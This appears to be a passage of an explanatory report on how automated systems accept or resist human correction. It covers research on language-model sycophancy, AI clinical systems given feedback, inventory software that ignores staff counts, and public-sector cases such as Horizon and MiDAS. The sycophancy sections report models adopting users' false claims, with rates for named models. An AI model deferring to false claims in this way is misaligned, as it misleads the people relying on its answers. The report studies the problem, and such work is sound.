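Some of those rejections may have had another cause. Apostolakis and colleagues didn't ask the neutral question about correct solutions, so they can't separate the effect of the student's insistence from a general tendency to find fault. The student also claimed to have quite strong evidence. Many people would doubt their own work if a professor and an answer key both disagreed with it, although a model that can solve the problem can check.

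### Newer models and the trade-off

The closest thing to a replication on current models is *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026). They gave four models multiple-choice questions along with a claim that a particular answer was correct. The claim came either from the user, as their own belief, or from a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert, a textbook or a software tool's output. In the comparison of the two, the model had first answered half of the questions wrongly, and the claim was true for those and false for the other half.

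Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and the trustworthy source's answer 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 78% and 98%. Opus 5 looks much better if judged only on sycophancy, but it also mostly ignored trustworthy sources.

If each of these figures is a simple average over the two halves, Opus 5 can't have accepted more than 42% of users' correct claims, even if it rejected every false one. Sonnet 5 must have accepted at least 56% of users' false claims, even if it accepted every correct one.

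Shapira and colleagues then added instructions that warned the models against deferring to users. The models followed users less, but also trustworthy sources, and the two declines were closely correlated (0.87, where 1 is a perfect correlation). In models with public weights, the team found a small set of weights that supported sycophancy and set them to zero. This reduced sycophancy and left general ability largely intact, but it also made the models less responsive to corrections from reliable sources.

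Sycophancy seems to be more than flattery, because telling a model that only an independent grader would see its answer made little difference to how often it followed the user's false claim. Shapira and colleagues argue that models treat a user's claim as evidence and give it too much weight. Simply reducing that weight will make a model less sycophantic but also more stubborn.

However, the trade-off may not be fixed. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) counts the right answers models abandon under pressure and the wrong ones they correct, and finds that the balance depends on how much a model is allowed to write before it answers. A model with room to reason can find its own mistake when challenged, even if the challenge contains no information. Sycophancy tests that allow only a very short reply may therefore make models look worse than they would in a longer conversation.

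Researchers also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Shapira and colleagues judge a change of answer by the evidence available at the time, so a model that ignores an unsupported claim has behaved reasonably even if the claim turns out to be true. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) takes a similar approach. It gives the model a document that supports one answer and a user who insists on another, and it counts the model as stubborn if it keeps its original answer despite the document. It does not cover whether models correct answers that were wrong from the start.

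This is a sensible way to judge a model's reasoning, but it doesn't help the shop worker much. The model has only her unsupported word that the shelf is empty, so it could ignore her, pass the test and still order no oat milk. Whoever sets up the system has to decide whether the model should treat her word as evidence.

### What a correction has to contain

Someone who knows that an AI system is wrong may be able to explain why, or may only be able to say "no". In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared these two kinds of correction in medicine. They replayed 300 cases from a Chinese cardiology department, a US hospital database and a public set of teaching cases. At each stage, an AI system saw only the information available by then, recommended tests and treatment, and advised whether to send the patient home. The systems included GPT-5.6 Sol and several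 smaller models.

A separate AI judge identified the first serious mistake in each case. Chen and colleagues then restarted the system from that point in four ways: with no feedback, with a message rejecting its decision and telling it to reconsider, with a structured correction, or with the same correction in ordinary prose. The structured correction stated the problem, the right action and the medical reason for it. It also listed acceptable next steps and withdrew any false information the system had relied on.

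Annotators with clinical backgrounds reviewed 150 cases without knowing which feedback the system had received. They checked whether the error was gone at the next stage, and whether the system made a new, unrelated decision within two stages that could have caused moderate or severe harm.

| Cases | Error resolved after rejection | Error resolved after structured correction | New potential harm after rejection | New potential harm after structured correction |
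|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese hospital | 26% | 74% | 19% | 28% |
| US database | 16% | 79% | 16% | 33% |
| Teaching cases | 32% | 67% | 25% | 31% |
| All | 24.8% | 73.6% | 19.7% | 30.2% |

The systems resolved 24.0% of the errors with no feedback, so a bare rejection achieved almost nothing. A doctor who could only press "reject" might refuse the recommendation in front of her but would have little influence on the next one. The format of the explanation hardly mattered, since the prose version resolved 72.6%.

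These results seem to conflict with *Room to Reconsider*, in which a challenge without content could help. The conflict may arise partly because Chen and colleagues limited the written justification for each decision to 150 characters, although some of the systems could reason before they answered. *Feedback Friction* falls in between. One Llama model scored 26.7 points higher on AIME with detailed feedback than when it was told only that its answer was wrong.

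Chen and colleagues also found that new potential harm followed structured corrections more often than bare rejections, by 10.5 points overall, with a plausible range of 1.9 to 19.1. Only 39.6% of the cases ended with the error resolved, a defensible decision and no new potential harm within two stages.

One likely reason is that the correction went out of date. Claims unsupported by the latest evidence made up 21% of new problems after a structured correction and 13% of those after a rejection. A blood thinner, for example, may be the right treatment on Monday and dangerous on Tuesday, once a test shows internal bleeding. A system that doesn't check Monday's correction against the new result would keep recommending the drug. People who correct a system may therefore have to keep watching it afterwards.

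The experiment is weaker evidence on whether these systems accept correction from people who are right. A model wrote the corrections, and the annotators rated only 72% of them as clinically valid. They confirmed the original error in just 84 of the 150 cases. In those 84, the advantage of a structured correction over a rejection was somewhat larger, at 54 points. Chen and colleagues also didn't include deliberately false corrections, so a system that obeyed every instruction would have done well. Clinicians don't always agree on what an error is. When ten annotators rated the same 50 suspected errors, their agreement on whether each was an error was only 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because the cases were replays of old records, the harm was only potential.

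Evidence about the source can also make a correction more persuasive. In Shapira and colleagues' tests, models followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. They responded especially strongly to the result of a lookup tool, and most of them responded nearly as strongly when the user merely reported that result. The shop worker might therefore do better to write "I scanned the shelf and the stockroom and found no cartons" than "I think we're out".

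But the models in these tests couldn't verify such reports, and they followed false ones too. A worker who hadn't scanned anything could write the same message and be just as persuasive, unless the system could check it against something else, such as the scanner's log.

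## What happens when a supply system does not accept what staff can see?

Unlike a language model, which can at least read a worker's message, most ordering software uses only its own records. What the worker sees on the shelf makes no difference unless somebody can change the record, so one wrong number can keep a product out of stock for months. Better ordering software doesn't remove this problem. Even the system at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, a well-documented success, subtracts whatever stock the record shows from the amount it orders.

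### From stock record to order

In automatic replenishment, software decides when to reorder a product and how much to order. Kang and Gershwin describe shops where a computer monitors each product's stock record and uses it to set the order. A simple system works in four steps, shown here for a shop that sells one jar of honey a day.

1. The stock record: the computer adds each delivery and subtracts each sale at the till.
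2. The sales forecast: the program averages daily sales over the past 28 days, which gives 1.
3. The reorder point: a delivery takes three days and the shop wants two jars in reserve, so the reorder point is 1 × 3 + 2, or 5.
4. The order: when the record, plus any honey already on its way, falls to 5 or below, the program orders enough to reach a target. Here the target is the reorder point plus two weeks' sales, or 19.

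Nobody looks at the shelf in any of these steps.

### A wrong count that sustains itself

Suppose the computer records the delivery of a case of 12 jars of honey, but the driver left the case at another branch. After the last jar on the shelf sells, the record still shows 12. Since that is above the reorder point, the program orders nothing. The store has no honey to sell, so the record stays at 12. Each day without a sale also lowers the forecast, and the reorder point falls with it.

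| Days with an empty shelf | Stock record | Forecast (jars a day) | Reorder point | Actual order | Order if the program accepted a count of 0 that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 19 |
| 7 | 12 | 0.75 | 4.25 | 0 | 15 |
| 14 | 12 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 11 |
| 21 | 12 | 0.25 | 2.75 | 0 | 7 |
| 28 | 12 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

*Inventory record inaccuracy in grocery retailing* (Rekik, Oliva and colleagues, 2025) calls this "inventory freezing". After four weeks, the data look just like those of a product with plenty of stock and no buyers, so a manager who saw only these figures might reasonably stop selling honey.

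The loop ends once the program accepts the worker's count. If she enters a zero on the first day, the program orders 19 jars and the error is gone. If she enters it on day 28, the program orders only two, because the forecast now includes four weeks in which nobody could buy honey. Somebody would also have to mark those weeks as out of stock so the program excludes them from the average. As with the oat milk, a manager who ordered honey by hand would fill the shelf but leave the 12 missing jars in the record.

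The opposite error is easier to notice. If the record is too low, the program orders too much, which ties up money and wastes perishable food. But customers can still buy the product, and staff can see the extra stock.

Software could also detect a frozen product from its sales. If customers buy independently of one another, at an average of one jar a day, the chance of selling none in *d* days is *e* to the power of −*d*. That is 5% for three days and 0.7% for five, so after five days it would make sense to send someone to look. The check is much slower for a product that sells once a fortnight on average. The chance of no sales in five days is then 70%, and the chance of no sales at all stays above 1% for more than nine weeks.

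The check has to use the forecast from before sales stopped. The current forecast falls with each day without sales, so after four weeks it would predict the zero sales that the shop was getting. The check should also prompt staff to look at the shelf rather than trigger an automatic order, because some products go unsold by chance. In a shop with 6,000 products that each sell about once a day, this would happen to around 40 of them in any five-day period.

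Rekik and colleagues describe a similar field experiment from 2016, in which Chuang and colleagues used runs of days without sales to predict which products had run out. Sales improved after staff were asked to count eight products that suffered from freezing.

*Big Data–Supply Chain Management Framework for Forecasting* (2023) lists another remedy: steadily lowering every stock record by the amount the shop expects to lose. This would eventually bring the honey's record down to the reorder point without anyone checking the stock. But nobody knows the exact loss, so the adjustment would also make some correct records wrong.

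### How common wrong records are

The best-known measurement, now old, comes from DeHoratius and Raman's *Inventory Record Inaccuracy* (2008), which examined nearly 370,000 stock records from 37 shops of one retailer and found 65% inaccurate. According to Rekik and colleagues, the records were off by an average of five units per product, or 35% of the average number on the shelf. A simulation in the 2008 paper suggested that frozen products cost the retailer about 1% of its sales, though DeHoratius and Raman thought the true loss was higher.

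Newer data look similar. Rekik and colleagues compared about 140,000 records with physical counts in 11 shops of a large UK grocer and found that 64.7% of the records were wrong. The record was too high in 39.4% of cases and too low in 25.3%. Most errors were small, with 90% of all differences within ten units.

A product freezes only if its shelf empties while the record is above the reorder point, so these figures don't mean that two-thirds of products are frozen. If the record shows 12 jars of honey and the shelf holds 9, customers can still buy honey and the record still falls with each sale. But when a shop keeps only a few of each product, a small error is enough to freeze one.

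The British grocer's managers could adjust the system's orders or place their own. But they had a lot to watch, because the shops in the study each carried between about 5,800 and 18,400 products. The full counts that would correct every record came about 150 days apart on average, so an error made just after one could last five months.

Rekik and colleagues then compared two similar convenience shops in an experiment without random assignment, and estimated that a full stock count raised sales across the whole shop by about 11% over the next two months. All of the increase came from products whose recorded stock had been too high, as expected from the honey example. However, one pair of shops is too few to treat 11% as typical. The grocer's counts also normally begin with a team tidying the shop and returning misplaced items, which might raise sales by itself.

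Corrections can introduce errors too. Rekik and colleagues mention a 1960 study in which Rinehart traced about 80% of record errors to the procedures for correcting them. That figure predates computerized records and may not describe a modern shop, but it is a reason to check a reported zero before trusting it.

### Starbucks' automated counting

In September 2025, Starbucks announced an app to improve stock records in its North American shops by counting milk, syrups and other drink ingredients. The Star's *Starbucks rolls out AI for inventory counting* (2025) describes how workers scanned the shelves with a tablet and the app flagged items running low. The app used AI to identify products from camera images and LIDAR, which measures distances with laser light.

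Starbucks said that its shops now counted stock eight times as often with the AI software, and Foodservice Equipment Reports' *Starbucks Adds AI-Powered Automated Counting* mentions a plan to automate restocking orders soon. NomadGo, which made the software, claimed that it was 99% accurate and in use at more than 11,000 shops.

Reuters reported in February 2026 that the app often miscounted or mislabelled items, confused similar kinds of milk and sometimes missed products. Starbucks's own promotional video showed the app counting several bottles but failing to recognise a peppermint syrup beside them. Starbucks told Reuters at the time that the app had improved product availability.

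Starbucks retired the app on 18 May 2026, about nine months after the rollout. An internal newsletter told staff to count milk and drink ingredients the same way as everything else. The company told Reuters that it wanted to "standardize how inventory is counted" and was working towards daily deliveries. It did not give the miscounts as its reason.

The most detailed account from a shop comes from Carl Addison, a shift supervisor near Seattle with nine years at the company. He told Rogelberg (2026), in *Starbucks quietly retired its AI agent just months after deployment*, that shops had to spend a lot of time rearranging their storerooms for the app, and that it "got less accurate over time". When the app overcounted a product, the shop received too little of it. According to the article, undercounts also led to small deliveries, although an undercount would normally bring in too much. Either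 the article got that detail wrong or the ordering system had other faults.

Starbucks supplied more favourable comments from staff. Rogelberg received a handful saying that stock-keeping and the display of stock levels had improved, while comments in the screenshots sent to Reuters praised the decision to drop the app. Both outlets quote an employee who thanked the company for ending automated counting and called the idea great but the execution difficult. The company chose these comments, and the critical accounts come from unnamed sources and one supervisor. The only published accuracy figure comes from the manufacturer.

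Neither Reuters nor Fortune, which published Rogelberg's article, reports whether staff could correct a wrong count. Retail Insight Network comes closest, mentioning that the app laid its results over the camera picture for "instant validation". This suggests that workers could see what the app had counted, but it doesn't show that they could change the number. The Starbucks case is therefore good evidence that an automated count can be wrong on a large scale, but not that a system refused its staff's corrections.

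The case does raise a problem that any shop with automated counting would face. More frequent counts help with random errors, because the next scan will probably be right, but not with a mistake the software makes every time. An app that reads 99 of 100 products correctly but always mistakes almond milk for oat milk will get the oat milk count wrong on every scan. If each scan also replaces the previous figure, a worker's correction will last only until the next scan unless she has some way to stop the app from overwriting it.

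### Amazon's staffing software

A supply system can also be wrong about where people should work. In June and July 2026, Business Insider published two reports about software that Amazon was testing in its warehouses, based on internal documents and messages. One program, called Full Facility Load Balancing, rechecks staffing about every three minutes and recommends moving workers from quiet areas to busy ones. Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026) puts the projected savings at nearly 7 million working hours and $193 million a year. Amazon calls those figures inaccurate and says they came from hypothetical models.

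Many managers did not follow the recommendations. IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the July report, lists their complaints. The software overreacted to brief dips in the number of packages and moved workers away from urgent jobs. It also stopped managers from reassigning idle workers, and workers could not take new tasks while systems synchronised. One manager wrote that the automatic moves left packages circling the warehouse instead of going through the first time. Another asked whether the software took into account that a large, strong man would be far better at catching up on a backlog than a small woman of 67.

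Some of these complaints involve facts that the software may not have had, and others involve its judgement. When the software lacks a fact, rejecting one recommendation doesn't supply it, so the software may recommend the same move three minutes later. Adding a worker's physical strength to the data would avoid that, but could also lead to age or sex discrimination.

The managers' motives were mixed, and some wanted to keep more people in their own area to protect its productivity. Amazon's documents also describe overstaffing and "hidden" hours that managers created by editing time records. So neither the high override rate at Amazon nor the low rate among the Polish clerks shows whether the software was right.

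Amazon concluded that recommendations alone were not enough. HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico* reports that Amazon argued in one document that nobody can meaningfully measure an algorithm's accuracy unless people have to follow it. Amazon's plans made "hard enforcement" the goal for 2026 and included a target for fewer manual changes, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers keep overriding its automated staffing software* (2026). Soon after the first test of enforcement began, a warehouse manager who could not overrule the software alone asked for enforcement to be turned off at once and promised to explain later. Within minutes, a product manager agreed to turn it off for the time being, as newmoney's *Amazon* also reports.

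The measurement argument is partly right. Suppose the software makes 100 recommendations, 70 of them good, and managers reject 20 of the 30 bad ones and 10 of the good ones. Of the 70 they follow, 60 are good, so the software appears to be right 86% of the time instead of 70%. It looks more accurate than it is because managers rejected most of its bad recommendations, and Amazon never finds out how the 30 rejected ones would have turned out.

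But enforcing every recommendation would show only how well the software performs alone, not whether managers would have done better. Amazon could find out by enforcing the recommendations on randomly chosen shifts, allowing overrides on the others, and comparing the results. It could also check some of the software's predictions, such as how many packages will arrive in the next hour, without enforcing anything. The target for fewer manual changes is a poor measure of success, because Amazon could meet it either by improving the software or by preventing managers from making changes.

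Amazon says the report's central claim is wrong. According to a spokesperson, the company is testing the software at a small number of US sites, managers still make the final staffing decisions, and the tools only give them better information. The company also says the documents came from an early stage of planning, the messages came from a few managers in a channel meant for feedback, and neither reflects the current system. Since the complaints date from a trial, they don't show how well the software works now. But the plan for enforcement is hard to reconcile with the statement that managers make the final decisions, unless Amazon has since dropped the plan.

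Amazon made a similar choice in the spring of 2019, when executives told managers at a warehouse called BFI4 to rely on an earlier staffing program, AutoFlow, whose recommendations changed every 15 minutes. BloombergQuint reports that managers could override it if they saw something go wrong but were mostly told to leave it alone. A former head of the shipping department said the instruction was to let "the train run into the wall" so that the software's developers could learn from it. He believed his own team would have done better. AutoFlow also overreacted to modest changes at first.

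Letting a program make mistakes can be a reasonable way to improve it when the mistakes do little harm and someone records them. In the meantime, the warehouse's workers and customers suffer the consequences. And if managers stop reporting problems because nobody acts on them, the developers will lose some of the information they hoped to collect.

### Why Alibaba's ordering system works

Automated ordering can also work well on a very large scale. Since October 2025, a system called DeepStock has ordered all the stock that Alibaba manages on Tmall, its online shopping platform. This covers more than 100,000 products in about 20 main warehouses, or over a million combinations of product and warehouse. In *DeepStock* (2026), Xie, Hao and colleagues explain how the system works and what kept it from ordering badly.

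DeepStock uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trying out decisions and receiving a score for the results. Alibaba trains it on 90 days of past sales, and the score gets worse when products run out or sit in the warehouse too long. In earlier systems of this kind, a neural network (a program that learns patterns from examples) set the order size directly. These systems were hard to train and could make obvious mistakes, such as placing a large order when the warehouse was already full.

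Xie and colleagues built two old ideas from inventory management into the calculation. First, the network chooses a target for total stock, and the system orders only the difference:

order = target − (stock held + stock on its way), or zero if the result is negative.

If the target is 100 units, with 70 in the warehouse and 20 on their way, the system orders 10. If there are 120 in the warehouse, it orders nothing. The network calculates the target from recent and longer-term sales, near and more distant forecasts, and a constant, and sets how much weight each gets. This keeps the target in proportion to demand, so one network can handle both products that sell 10 a week and products that sell 10,000.

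In a test on Alibaba's past data, the version that used both rules performed best. With the same learning method but neither rule, the share of days when products were out of stock was about 10 percentage points higher, and goods stayed in the warehouse about six days longer. The rules steer the network's training towards sensible orders, but Xie and colleagues point out that it could in principle learn to cancel out both, so bad orders are still possible. Columbia Business School slightly overstates the rules' effect when it describes the improved systems as "forced to respect basic inventory logic".

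The system also did well in use, though its gains were smaller than the first trial suggested. In July 2024, Alibaba tried it on 10% of its imported products. These products spent 9.53 fewer days in the warehouse than the other 90% and ran out slightly less often. But Alibaba had picked products with serious stock problems, and such products often improve anyway.

The wider rollout in April 2025 gives a better estimate. Xie and colleagues compared the actual results with a simulation of what the old system would have done under the same delivery delays. Imported products spent one day less in the warehouse and domestic products two days less, with no noticeable change in how often products ran out. Alibaba estimates that this reduced its stock by 350 million yuan (about $50 million) and saves 13.3 million yuan a year in financing costs.

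*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists human readability as an advantage of this form of policy. A planner who sees a strange order can check whether the target or the stock figure caused it, which is much harder when a neural network produces only the final order quantity.

None of this protects DeepStock from a wrong stock figure. Its formula subtracts the recorded stock, so if the record shows 12 units that don't exist, the order will be up to 12 units too small. When a product sells out, Alibaba corrects its sales data by estimating, from the time the stock ran out, how many more customers would have bought it. This correction would prevent the falling forecast in the honey example only if the record showed that the honey had run out. With 12 jars on record, the system would presumably treat the missing sales as a lack of demand.

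Alibaba may suffer less from this than a shop would, because no customers walk through its warehouses. Rekik and colleagues call customers a major cause of record errors in shops, but note that wrong records are common in warehouses too. In the British grocer's shops, the same formula would start from a wrong stock figure for nearly two products in three.

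## What happened when public bodies believed the computer and not the person?

When a public body acts on a wrong record, it may demand money from someone, accuse them of fraud or cut off their food or care. In four well-documented cases, from Britain, Michigan, Arkansas and the Indian state of Telangana, people told officials that the computer had made a mistake, but the officials believed the computer. Courts and official reviews later found that many of these people were right.

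### The Post Office's missing money

The UK's Post Office introduced Horizon, accounting software from Fujitsu, in 1999. Horizon, which did not use machine learning, added up each branch's transactions to work out how much cash and stock the branch should hold. If the sub-postmaster, the self-employed person running the branch, counted less, the difference was a shortfall.

An invented example shows how a software fault can create a shortfall. A branch holds £5,000 when a customer pays in £400, and the software records the deposit twice. The drawer now contains £5,400, but the screen shows £5,800. However carefully the sub-postmaster counts the notes, the accounts will still show her £400 short. If she gives up and pays the £400 herself, the accounts will balance with nothing in them to indicate a fault, and it will look as though she had lost the money and replaced it.

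The Post Office treated shortfalls as real losses, held sub-postmasters liable for them and prosecuted many. The courts presumed a computer was working correctly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't. Asian Voice's *Post Office scandal* (2025) reports around 1,000 wrongful convictions and says thousands more sub-postmasters lost their posts or were suspended. Some sub-postmasters went to prison, according to *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025), the public inquiry's official summary of its first volume.

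A group of 555 sub-postmasters eventually sued together. The High Court of Justice's *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019) dealt with the software, including whether its faults could cause shortfalls, what information sub-postmasters could obtain, and whether anyone else could access their accounts remotely. *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (Green, Donnelly and colleagues, 2020) explains that the court found numerous problems with Horizon and ruled for the sub-postmasters. The claimants' barristers wrote that article, but the judgment's appendix, *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019), supports it. The appendix lists the faults in both the original and the later online version of Horizon, with the years in which branches experienced them.

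Only the Post Office and Fujitsu could have traced and repaired these faults. The inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, wrote in Volume 1 that several senior people at the Post Office knew of bugs in the original version of Horizon but "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate", as quoted in the Morning Star's *Post Office Horizon scandal* (2025). He found, more cautiously, that a wider group of employees "knew or at the least should have known" that the system could make errors, according to Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had "disastrous impact on victims"*. So some people hid what they knew, while others may never have checked. In *We apologise unreservedly*, the Post Office's present chair, Railton, admits that the company "did not listen to postmasters".

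Volume 1 also found that the scandal may have led to at least 13 suicides. Compensation came late, but by 31 July 2026 claimants had received about £1,666 million, according to the UK government's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026). It went to more than 13,300 people, an average of roughly £125,000 each, though individual amounts vary widely. About £1,026 million went through the scheme for shortfalls and £387 million through the two schemes for people with convictions. Running the schemes had cost another £126.1 million in legal fees by the end of June, not including the claimants' own lawyers, according to the government's *Post Office Horizon redress legal costs data as of 30 June 2026* (2026).

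### Michigan's automatic findings of fraud

Horizon prosecutions had to go through a court, but in October 2013 a Michigan computer system called MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) began automatically issuing findings of unemployment fraud. It also searched six years of old claims, so some of the accused had received the disputed benefits as early as 2007, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. The findings seem to have come from fixed rules, not machine learning.

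The state then imposed penalties and took money from people's wages and tax refunds. Bridge Michigan describes an electrician whom the state billed for $13,000 and a woman who declared bankruptcy. The people accused could see what they supposedly owed, but they had to show that they hadn't lied, perhaps on a form they had filled in years before. The Michigan Attorney General's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022) recounts that the lawsuit that followed accused the state of seizing assets without due process.

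The state's unemployment agency could have corrected any of these findings by having an employee read the file, but for about two years it mostly relied on the computer. By the time the state settled a federal lawsuit over the findings, it had confirmed that more than 20,000 of about 50,000 were false and was still reviewing others, according to InsuranceNewsNet.

The review covered more than 62,000 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed. According to Michigan Public (2017), the agency reversed about 44,000 of them, or 70%, and refunded $20.8 million. The state had also dropped criminal charges against 186 people. Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017) gives the exact number of cases as 62,784, involving 49,910 people, but reports that the review reversed 85% of the accusations, which doesn't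 fit with 44,000 reversals. The 85% figure may refer only to cases that the computer decided alone. The state had earlier acknowledged an error rate of 93% for findings that no human had reviewed.

MiDAS treated each of those unreviewed findings as certain, though only about 7% of them were right. The agency itself later cleared 70% of the cases in which people had not appealed, so the lack of an appeal was not a sign of guilt.

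The refunds did not cover the harm done by seizures. A class action over that harm, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, took far longer than the refunds. The plaintiffs sued in 2015, reached the Michigan Supreme Court twice and agreed to a $20 million settlement in October 2022, which received court approval in January 2024. Carr (2024) writes in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that the roughly 3,000 plaintiffs will get back more than the agency took from them.

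They are a small part of the nearly 50,000 people in the review. One reason, according to a Detroit Free Press article in the AI Incident Database, is that only people who had assets seized on or after 9 March 2015 qualified for the settlement. Someone whose wages the state took only in 2014 could not claim, even if the accusation was wrong.

### Hours of home care in Arkansas

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of help a disabled person needed at home each week. The state then switched to a formula. A nurse still visited and asked a long list of questions, but a flowchart used about 60 of the answers to place the person in a category, which determined the hours. The formula used no machine learning and fit on about 20 printed pages. For some people, scoring three instead of four on a single item meant dozens fewer hours a month.

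According to the federal appeal ruling *Elder v. Gillespie* (Smith, 2022), almost half of the people on the programme lost hours. That alone doesn't show that the formula was wrong. The state argued that nurses had been inconsistent and open to favouritism, and said that many people had gained hours. But some of the cuts were hard to explain, because the people affected hadn't improved. Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy and needs almost constant care, went from 56 hours a week to 32, and Ethel Jacobs went from 46 to 35, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*.

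People knew that their hours had been cut although their physical condition hadn't changed, but they couldn't see the formula. Nurses couldn't explain the result either and told people that the computer had decided it. Appeals offered little help because people didn't know which answers had caused the cut. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas, says that at one point 196 people had appealed and only nine had won, mostly on procedural grounds.

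The nurses were the obvious people to correct a bad result, but the state had deliberately taken away their power to do so. The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information* says that the federal government approved the new programme on the understanding that Arkansas would use an objective tool to allocate hours. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled-care tool* reports that when the state later asked whether it could manage without the formula, a federal official replied that it couldn't let nurses allocate hours at their discretion. The rule was meant to ensure equal treatment, but it left nobody at the bedside who could fix a mistake.

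During the federal lawsuit, De Liban asked Brant Fries, a researcher who had helped develop the formula, to work out Jacobs's category by hand from her assessment. After a break, the state's lawyer told the court that the software had used the wrong calculation for her, and the state restored her hours. The vendor had installed a version of the formula that left out diabetes, and had also coded cerebral palsy wrongly. The Markup (2020) reports that these errors reduced the hours of hundreds of people, who had little chance of challenging the result without the lawsuit.

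Fries disputed that leaving out the diabetes items was an error. He estimated that the omission had reduced the hours of about 19% of beneficiaries, but he considered it a marginal choice, which New York had also made. The vendor admitted the cerebral palsy mistake. Correcting an input or a line of code can fix that mistake, but the dispute over the diabetes items is about how much care a person with diabetes should get.

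Finding the fault took a lot of skilled work. The court awarded Legal Aid $83,787.30, mostly for 378.9 hours of lawyers' time, according to Justia's *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016). Jacobs had died by then, so the money was payable on behalf of her estate.

The two court rulings against the state also did not depend on whether the formula gave people the right number of hours. In November 2016, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas found for Jacobs in *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016) because the state had given her inadequate notice of the cut. The state rewrote its letters and kept using the formula. In May 2018, a state judge barred the formula because the state had not adequately announced the new rule to the public. The state responded with an emergency rule that let it continue, and the Arkansas Supreme Court accepted this by five votes to two, as the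 Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

Arkansas replaced the formula in January 2019 with another assessment tool, which also used an algorithm. The state later cut three people's care before their appeals were decided, which violated the rules, and they went two to three months without services. It called this a mistake and in 2023 agreed to pay $460,000, including $120,000 to each of the three, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023). The settlement didn't cover the people who had lost hours under the 2016 formula. In internal emails about the cerebral palsy mistake, some officials had suggested that anyone who hadn't appealed had given up the right to object, while another official argued for compensating them.

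### Telangana's cancelled ration cards

Arkansas took away its nurses' discretion, but Telangana let its officials disagree with the computer if they gave reasons and evidence. They could accept its answer without giving either. Sterz and colleagues' concern about reports that discourage overrides applies here, because an official with a long queue of applicants could finish each case more easily by accepting the computer's answer.

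Samagra Vedika, a computer system, searches up to 30 government databases for anything that would disqualify a family from subsidised food, such as a car, a government job or a business. Names and addresses vary between databases, so the system uses machine learning to estimate whether two entries belong to the same person. Amnesty International (2024) expressed concern about reports that the state had attributed cars and other assets to the wrong people and then cut off their benefits.

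Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024), part of an investigation for Al Jazeera, tells the story of Bismillah Bee, a widow who peels garlic for a living in Hyderabad. The algorithm matched her husband, a rickshaw puller called Syed Ali, with a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali. With help from a charity, Bee obtained the car's registration number and found its real owner. Officials agreed that the match was wrong but then refused her application because her family's income was too high, which was also untrue. She went without rations for more than seven years. A ration card would have let her and her husband buy up to 12 kilograms of rice for 12 rupees instead of about 480.

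Another applicant, Maher Bee, was refused over a car that her family didn't own. Her husband has a paralysed leg and can't drive. The state High Court found her eligible in November 2023, but The Reporters' Collective's *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead* reports that she still had no rice while she waited for the government to issue new cards.

Telangana cancelled about 1.86 million ration cards between 2014 and 2019. Samagra Vedika, the matching system, did not cause all of these cancellations, and it is unknown how many it caused. The state introduced it to the food programme only in 2016, and The Caravan's *Cancelled ration cards deprived Telangana's poor of food rations amid lockdown* links the cancellations to a search that used national identity numbers to find duplicate cards. But Deccan Herald's *Supreme Court questions Telangana over cancelling 21 lakh ration cards*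 attributes the cancellations at issue in the court case to a computer algorithm with 17 criteria.

The recheck followed a petition by an activist, S. Q. Masood, on behalf of everyone who had lost a card. He argued that they had received no hearing. The High Court dismissed the petition in 2021, but in April 2022 the Supreme Court of India, in *S Q Masood vs State Of Telangana* (2022), ordered the state to verify in the field all the cards it had cancelled under a 2016 directive. It also told the state to consider cardholders' objections without delay, but awarded them nothing for the food they had missed.

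By July 2022, the state had received 491,899 applications for verification and processed 205,734. It approved 15,471 of those, or 7.5%. The Pulitzer Center's article treats this as a minimum error rate for the cancellations, but the true rate could be lower. Only about a quarter of the affected families had applied, and those who knew they were entitled may have been the most likely to do so. Some families may also have become eligible after losing their cards. The true rate could also be higher, because other entitled people may have died, moved or given up, and the officials doing the recheck may have been as reluctant to contradict the computer as those who had refused Bismillah Bee.

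The state says that in-person checks were opaque and led to corruption, which is a serious objection to simply restoring them. According to South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards*, the state says the algorithm filters out up to 95% of spurious applications, and has used the same technology again to issue new cards. The government has said that the system assigns a vehicle or house to the wrong person in less than 5% of cases.

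The system could do a lot of harm even if both figures were true. Suppose that 1,000 families apply and 100 of them are ineligible. The system rejects 95 of those, but it also rejects 5% of the 900 eligible families, which is 45. About one in three of the 140 families it rejects are therefore entitled to food. An official who knows only that the system is "95% accurate" would have far too little reason to listen to a woman who says she has no car.

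### Why correction took so long

| System | Machine learning | What the person had to disprove | How complaints came together | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | No | A shortfall in the branch accounts | 555 sub-postmasters sued as a group | About 20 years from introduction to the 2019 judgment |
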